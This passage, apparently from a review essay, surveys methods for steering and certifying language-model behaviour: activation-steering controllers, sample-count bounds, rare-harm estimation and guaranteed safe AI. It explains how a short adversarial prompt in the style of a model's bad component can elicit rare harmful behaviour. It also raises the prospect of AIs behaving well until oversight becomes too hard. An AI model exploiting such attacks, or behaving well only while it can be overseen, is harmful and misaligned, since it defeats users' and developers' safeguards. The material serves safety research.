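If the activations already have the desired value, A-LQR adds nothing. The matrix $K_\ell$ comes from the *linear-quadratic regulator*, a classic method that minimizes a weighted sum of squared errors and squared corrections. To calculate it, the researchers treat each layer as approximately linear and estimate how a change at one layer will affect the next. They compute the matrices once in advance and reuse them for every prompt.

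The approximation is far from perfect. In Gemma-2-2B, the linear versions of a layer for different prompts had a similarity of about 0.8 (on a scale from 0 to 1) in the early and late layers, but around 0.5 in the middle layers, even for prompts on related subjects. Feedback makes up for some of this error because each layer's correction responds to the activations that actually reach it.

The table shows the results, in percentages, before and after steering. The researchers used the MMLU exam to check for side effects in both experiments.

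| Model | Toxic outputs | MMLU, steered against toxicity | Truthful answers | MMLU, steered for truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16 → 0.18 | 54.5 → 53.6 | 50.6 → 73.2 | 51.9 → 48.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14 → 0.12 | 66.0 → 67.1 | 47.4 → 65.8 | 64.7 → 65.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26 → 0.12 | 79.4 → 78.5 | 55.2 → 80.8 | 78.8 → 71.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 3.72 → 0.22 | 82.5 → 82.8 | 57.0 → 86.8 | 82.8 → 75.4 |

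A-LQR reduced toxic outputs to 0.12% with little change in exam scores. Adding a vector to Llama-3-8B reduced them to 0.56% but lowered the exam score by 18 points. A simpler feedback controller with the same target values as A-LQR reduced them to 0.66% and left the exam score almost unchanged. A-LQR's advantage over the simpler controller suggests that even a rough model of the layers is a useful addition to feedback.

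Steering for truthfulness had a larger side effect, lowering both Qwen models' exam scores by about seven points. On the 14B model, another method, ODESteer, made 75% of answers truthful and lowered the score by less than one point, so A-LQR didn't have the best trade-off in every case. Steering against toxicity also had a drawback on Gemma-2-2B, where perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is according to another language model, rose by 37%.

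These side effects are possible because the feedback tracks a single number per layer. A-LQR can hold that number exactly at its target while the activations change in every other direction. The number is also only a proxy for the behavior, and Skifstad and colleagues acknowledge that other features can affect the behavior. They prove a limit on how far the number can deviate from its target, but the limit depends on constants they estimated from samples, and it applies to activations rather than to the truth or toxicity of the text.

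Tracking more directions would help with side effects that have already been identified, and A-LQR can steer several concepts at once. But its evaluation covered only a few measures of text quality and general knowledge, whereas Ong and colleagues scored 67 behaviors. The controller also operates while the model computes each token, so it gets no information about how users respond to the finished answer or what they do months later.

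## What it takes to guarantee behavior on every input

Feedback can correct errors that an operator measures, but a guarantee also has to cover inputs that nobody has tried. For most learned systems, the only evidence about those inputs comes from tests on other inputs.

### What a clean test can certify

Suppose that a model fails on a fraction $p$ of inputs and a tester draws $n$ inputs at random. The chance that the model passes every test is $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $p$, the tester needs enough clean tests to bring this chance down to 5%:

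$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\ \approx\ \frac{3}{p}$$

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, all clean | Failures in a billion uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | 1,000 |

These test counts are minimums because they assume that no test fails. A tester who accepts one failure needs 473 tests instead of 299 to rule out a failure rate of 1%.

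The number of tests needed grows slowly with the number of behaviors checked, but much faster as the failures to be ruled out become rarer. Ong and colleagues scored 67 behaviors. Ruling out a 1% failure rate for one behavior with 95% confidence takes 299 tests. To do so for all 67 with the same overall confidence, a tester can divide the 5% error allowance by 67, which raises the number to only 717. This assumes that the tester can score every response for every behavior.

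### Testing which outcomes a user can get

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) uses similar arithmetic to find out how well a user can control a generative model. It treats a conversation as a control process in which the opening text is the starting state, the user's messages are the inputs, and each reply is the next state. The output is a measurement of the reply, such as its length. The model is controllable over a set of outputs if users can get every output in the set from any opening text.

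To find out which outputs are reachable from one opening, they divide the possible outputs into $N$ bins and sample $m$ conversations. A bin with a probability of at least $p$ escapes all the samples with a chance of at most $(1-p)^m$. The chance of missing any such bin is therefore at most $N(1-p)^m$, and keeping it below $\delta$ requires

$$m\ \ge\ \max\left(N,\ \frac{\ln(\delta/N)}{\ln(1-p)}\right)$$

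With 10 bins and 95% confidence, 528 samples are enough to find every outcome that has a probability of at least 1%. With a single bin, the formula gives the 299 tests in the table. Finding every outcome with a probability of at least one in a million takes about 5.3 million samples with 10 bins. You can use the formula without knowing how the model works, so it applies to any model.

Covering many openings requires many more samples. Suppose the tester wants outcomes reachable from at least 90% of openings and allows errors of 5% at each stage. The tester then needs 57 openings, according to a second theorem. Keeping the overall confidence near 90% takes about 930 samples from each, or 53,000 in all.

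Cheng and colleagues tested three small language models, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B. In one task, the user asked for a story with a given level of formality. After each miss, the user told the model how formal the story had been and repeated the target. Without examples, none of the models could cover the full range of formality within five turns. With five examples in the first message, Qwen and Gemma could, but SmolLM still couldn't. The models often overshot the target despite the feedback.

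Control was worse on some simpler tasks. When the models were asked for sentences with an average word length between 2 and 10 letters, the controllable part of that range was 7% for Qwen, 18% for SmolLM and 61% for Gemma. Only Qwen was fully controllable when asked for an even or an odd number. The best image generator typically missed the requested number of objects by 3.5, on requests for 0 to 20.

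These results count against the claim that narrow steering is always easy, since each task has a single, measurable target. Control improved with model size, so the much larger models in wide use may not fail in the same way. But a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, asked to write stories at a given level of formality on a scale from 0 to 1, still missed the target by about 0.25 on average. Stories of random formality would have missed by 0.33.

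Guaranteeing behavior on every input is also a stricter standard than shifting average behavior. SmolLM usually gave an even or odd number correctly, but it failed the controllability test because its success depended on the opening. A model can pass the test and still not follow the user's requests. Two image generators could produce every level of color saturation, but the level they produced had a correlation of less than 0.1 with the level the user requested.

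### Estimating failures too rare to see

Many safety tests sample one answer per prompt, but a model's answers vary between samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 313 plainly harmful requests, with no tricks to get around refusals. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

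Drawing 10,000 answers to every prompt is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*. They steer the model's activations to make harmful answers common, draw $k$ answers $x_i$ from the steered model, and correct for the steering:

$$\hat Q=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, $p$ is the original model's probability of giving the answer, and $q$ is the steered model's. Suppose steering makes each harmful answer a thousand times as likely, which raises their total probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10. About 50 of 500 answers drawn from the steered model will be harmful. Each counts as a thousandth, so the estimate is about 0.05/500, or 1 in 10,000. Drawing 500 answers from the original model would probably have produced no harmful ones.

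The method matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Activation steering is therefore useful for measuring a behavior even when its side effects make it a poor way to control that behavior. But the tester needs the model's weights and a judge that recognizes harm, which in this case was another language model. A small sample can also miss a kind of harm that the steered model rarely produces.

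Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, address a different shortage. A test contains far fewer prompts than a model will receive in use. They estimate how likely each test prompt is to produce the behavior, then extrapolate from the ten highest estimates. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that if $p$ is the highest probability among $n$ prompts, then $-\ln p$ should shrink as a power of $n$.

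For example, suppose that $-\ln p$ is 16 for the worst prompt in 100 and 8 for the worst in 1,000. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, it will be 4 at 10,000 and 2 at 100,000. The worst prompt's $p$ therefore rises from about one in 9 million to 0.03%, 1.8% and 14%. A model that looked safe in a test with 1,000 prompts would often fail on at least one prompt out of 100,000.

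Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on Claude models from 2024, using prompts asking how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used a sample of 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all sample sizes in their main test, 72% were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so the remaining forecasts must have missed by factors in the thousands. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error.

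A developer can use a forecast like this to decide which failures to expect and fix. It isn't a guarantee, because it has no stated probability of being wrong. Jones and colleagues also checked it only up to a thousandfold extrapolation, while a widely used model answers billions of prompts a day.

### Why a bound lapses when the inputs change

All of these methods rely on later inputs resembling the tests. Suppose a model fails on 10% of medical questions and on nothing else, and one test question in a thousand is medical. Its overall failure rate is 0.01%, and it will pass all 299 tests 97% of the time. If more patients then start using the model and medical questions grow to a fifth of its use, the failure rate rises to 2%, twice the limit the tester certified, although the model hasn't changed.

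*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver having to step in, and infers that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. By the arithmetic above, we can be only 63% confident in that claim, and 95% confidence would take three million miles without an intervention. Even then, the result could stop applying if human drivers got used to such cars and began to drive more aggressively around them.

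Much smaller changes can matter for language models. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. They estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer about once in 8 million tries when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. For the worst of the 25 rewordings, which asked for the leading method to encourage "xenophobic stances", the estimate was 28%. The first estimate is too small to check by direct sampling, but the gap is so large that a test of one wording is poor evidence about another.

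Testing many wordings helps. Estimates for 30% of the reworded requests accurately predicted how bad the worst of the other 70% would be. But all the rewordings came from the same model with the same instructions. Real users bring new subjects and purposes, and the systems can change what people ask for.

### When an attacker chooses the input

An attacker doesn't pick prompts at random. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that, under certain assumptions, some prompt will bring out any bad behavior that training has made rare but not removed. They describe the model as a mixture of a badly behaved component $P_-$ and a well-behaved one $P_+$:

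$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+$$

The weight $\alpha$ of the bad component can be tiny. But a prompt written in the style of the bad component is evidence, by Bayes' rule, that the bad component should continue the text. If each such sentence is $e^{\beta}$ times as likely under $P_-$ as under $P_+$, the odds in favor of the bad component after $n$ sentences are

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,e^{\beta n}$$

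However small $\alpha$ is, the exponential eventually overtakes it. To bring the model's average behavior within $\epsilon$ of the bad component's, the attacker needs a prompt of about this many sentences:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}+\ln\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\ln 4\right)$$

With $\beta$ at 10, $\epsilon$ at 0.05 and $\alpha$ at one in a million, the required attack length is 1.8 sentences, so a two-sentence attack is enough. Making the bad component a thousand times rarer adds 0.7 of a sentence to that length, and generating 100 answers and choosing the best one adds less than half a sentence. A fixed instruction to behave well adds more, because the attack has to grow in proportion to the instruction's length.

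A test of the theory used the chat version of Llama 2 13B. The hostile prompt was made of sentences written by a copy of the model that had been fine-tuned to behave badly. The chat model began to behave badly after about three of these sentences, roughly as the theory predicts. The copy stood in for the model's own bad component, because there is no known way to extract such a component from a real model.

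The theorem assumes that the bad component stays bad after every prompt, and that its text remains distinguishable from good text as the prompt grows. It also assumes that the attacker can write a long enough prompt and that nothing intervenes while the model runs. Each assumption suggests a defense. An operator can limit the length of prompts or filter bad answers from the model's output, though a learned filter also fails sometimes. The theorem also does not apply to activation steering, but the guarantee that the same group later proved for steering has exceptions and comes with some loss of accuracy.

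The 2023 result shows that making a behavior rarer, without removing it or adding another safeguard, can't guarantee how a system will behave on every prompt. It doesn't show that safe systems are impossible.

### Proving safety instead of sampling it

Dalrymple and colleagues propose that developers of the most capable systems should have to provide a quantitative guarantee. They point out that OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT's technology, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory helped reduce that rate to below 0.4%.

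The *guaranteed safe AI* proposal has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least a bound on the probability that it won't.

Suppose a learned system sets the doses for an insulin pump. The specification might require that the patient's blood sugar never fall below a certain level. The world model would describe how blood sugar responds to insulin, food and exercise. The verifier would check that no dose the system could choose violates the specification in any situation the world model allows.

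The world model is the hardest part to get right. If it leaves out alcohol, which can also lower blood sugar, the proof can be correct while the patient is still in danger. To be cautious, Dalrymple and colleagues want the model to allow for more possibilities than will really occur. But a model that allows for nearly anything may rule out every useful dose. For a chatbot or a feed, the world model would have to include how people react to what they read, which the experiments on feeds show is very hard to predict.

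A specification can fail even if the world model is perfect. "Blood sugar above this level" is easy to write down, while "no harm to the user" requires definitions of both harm and causation. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and suggest using several specifications at once, or a probability distribution over them. This reduces dependence on any single definition, but anything that all the specifications omit remains unprotected, like the attributes omitted from the reward in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem.

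A verifier can't check every prompt one at a time, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{500}$ possible prompts of 100 tokens. It has to reason about whole sets of prompts and about billions of weights. It can sometimes avoid this by verifying a simpler component. If ordinary code caps every insulin dose, for example, the verifier can check the cap and ignore the neural network. This approach doesn't work for a property such as honesty, which no simple rule can check.

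Partial knowledge of a system's structure can also reduce the number of tests needed. If two safeguards each fail once in a thousand times, and their failures are independent, they fail together once in a million times. About 3,000 clean tests of each could then replace 3 million tests of the pair. But if the second safeguard fails in 1% of the cases where the first does, they fail together ten times as often. The tester needs a good argument that the failures are independent, because confirming it by testing the pair would again take about 3 million tests.

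Dalrymple led Safeguarded AI, a research program based on this approach, at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In November 2025, ARIA (2025) said it had dropped a planned phase of machine-learning research because it expected ordinary frontier models to gain many of the necessary abilities soon anyway. Nora Ammann, who has since taken over as director, writes in the program's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that the original aim was to show that frontier AI could deliver economic value in safety-critical fields.

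The program is moving toward applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* update. ARIA is also putting £22 million into eight projects that test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are correct. The three parts are easiest to supply in these fields, because engineers can describe exactly what a processor does, and a specification can be as simple as forbidding a program to write outside its own memory. One aim of the projects is to contain AI agents. Success would make the software around AI systems more secure, but it would not by itself guarantee anything about what a language model writes.

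### When average reliability is enough

Perhaps most uses don't need such guarantees. Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose's essay *AI is easy to control* put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (Byrnes, 2023) quotes their main arguments and disputes several of them.

They mainly argue that developers have far better access to an AI than parents or teachers have to a child. Developers can change every weight and use optimization to calculate which changes will produce a desired behavior. They can also control what the AI sees, reset its memory and repeat an experiment as often as they like. Pope later stressed that this advantage doesn't depend on understanding how the system works inside.

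With access to the weights, Zhao and colleagues could mostly confine a trained habit to one prompt, and Angell and colleagues could estimate rare harms from a few hundred samples. But repeating an experiment reduces only random noise and doesn't add the prompts that nobody thought to include.

Byrnes objects that an AI that keeps learning while in use will differ from the one developers tested. Belrose replies in the comments on Byrnes's post that developers can include this learning in their experiments. They can, but the results will hold only if the AI's later experiences are similar to those in the experiments.

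Pope and Belrose also expect control to extend to superhuman AI, because each generation of controllable systems can help control the next. A commenter accepted this argument provided that each generation can ensure the next is truly aligned. If developers can only add safeguards that prevent a catastrophe, control could fail at a later generation. AIs might behave well until their tasks became too hard for people to oversee, and their average behavior on earlier tasks would not reveal the problem in advance.

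For many current uses, though, average reliability is a sensible standard. If a writing assistant spoils one draft in a million and each spoiled draft wastes five minutes, users lose about 83 hours over a billion drafts. The same reasoning covers a dull video in a feed or a summary that a reader can easily check. In these cases, each failure does little harm, someone is likely to notice it, and the total harm is roughly the number of failures times the harm from each one.

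That calculation no longer holds if a single failure can do irreversible damage, if many copies of a model can fail in the same way at once, or if someone is looking for the failure. An attacker who can try a prompt 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting an answer that the model gives once in 10,000 tries.

Operators can sometimes change which standard a system has to meet. If an agent only drafts payments for a person to approve, good average performance can be enough. If it can send the money itself, the operator needs a stronger safeguard, such as a spending limit in ordinary code that the agent can't change.
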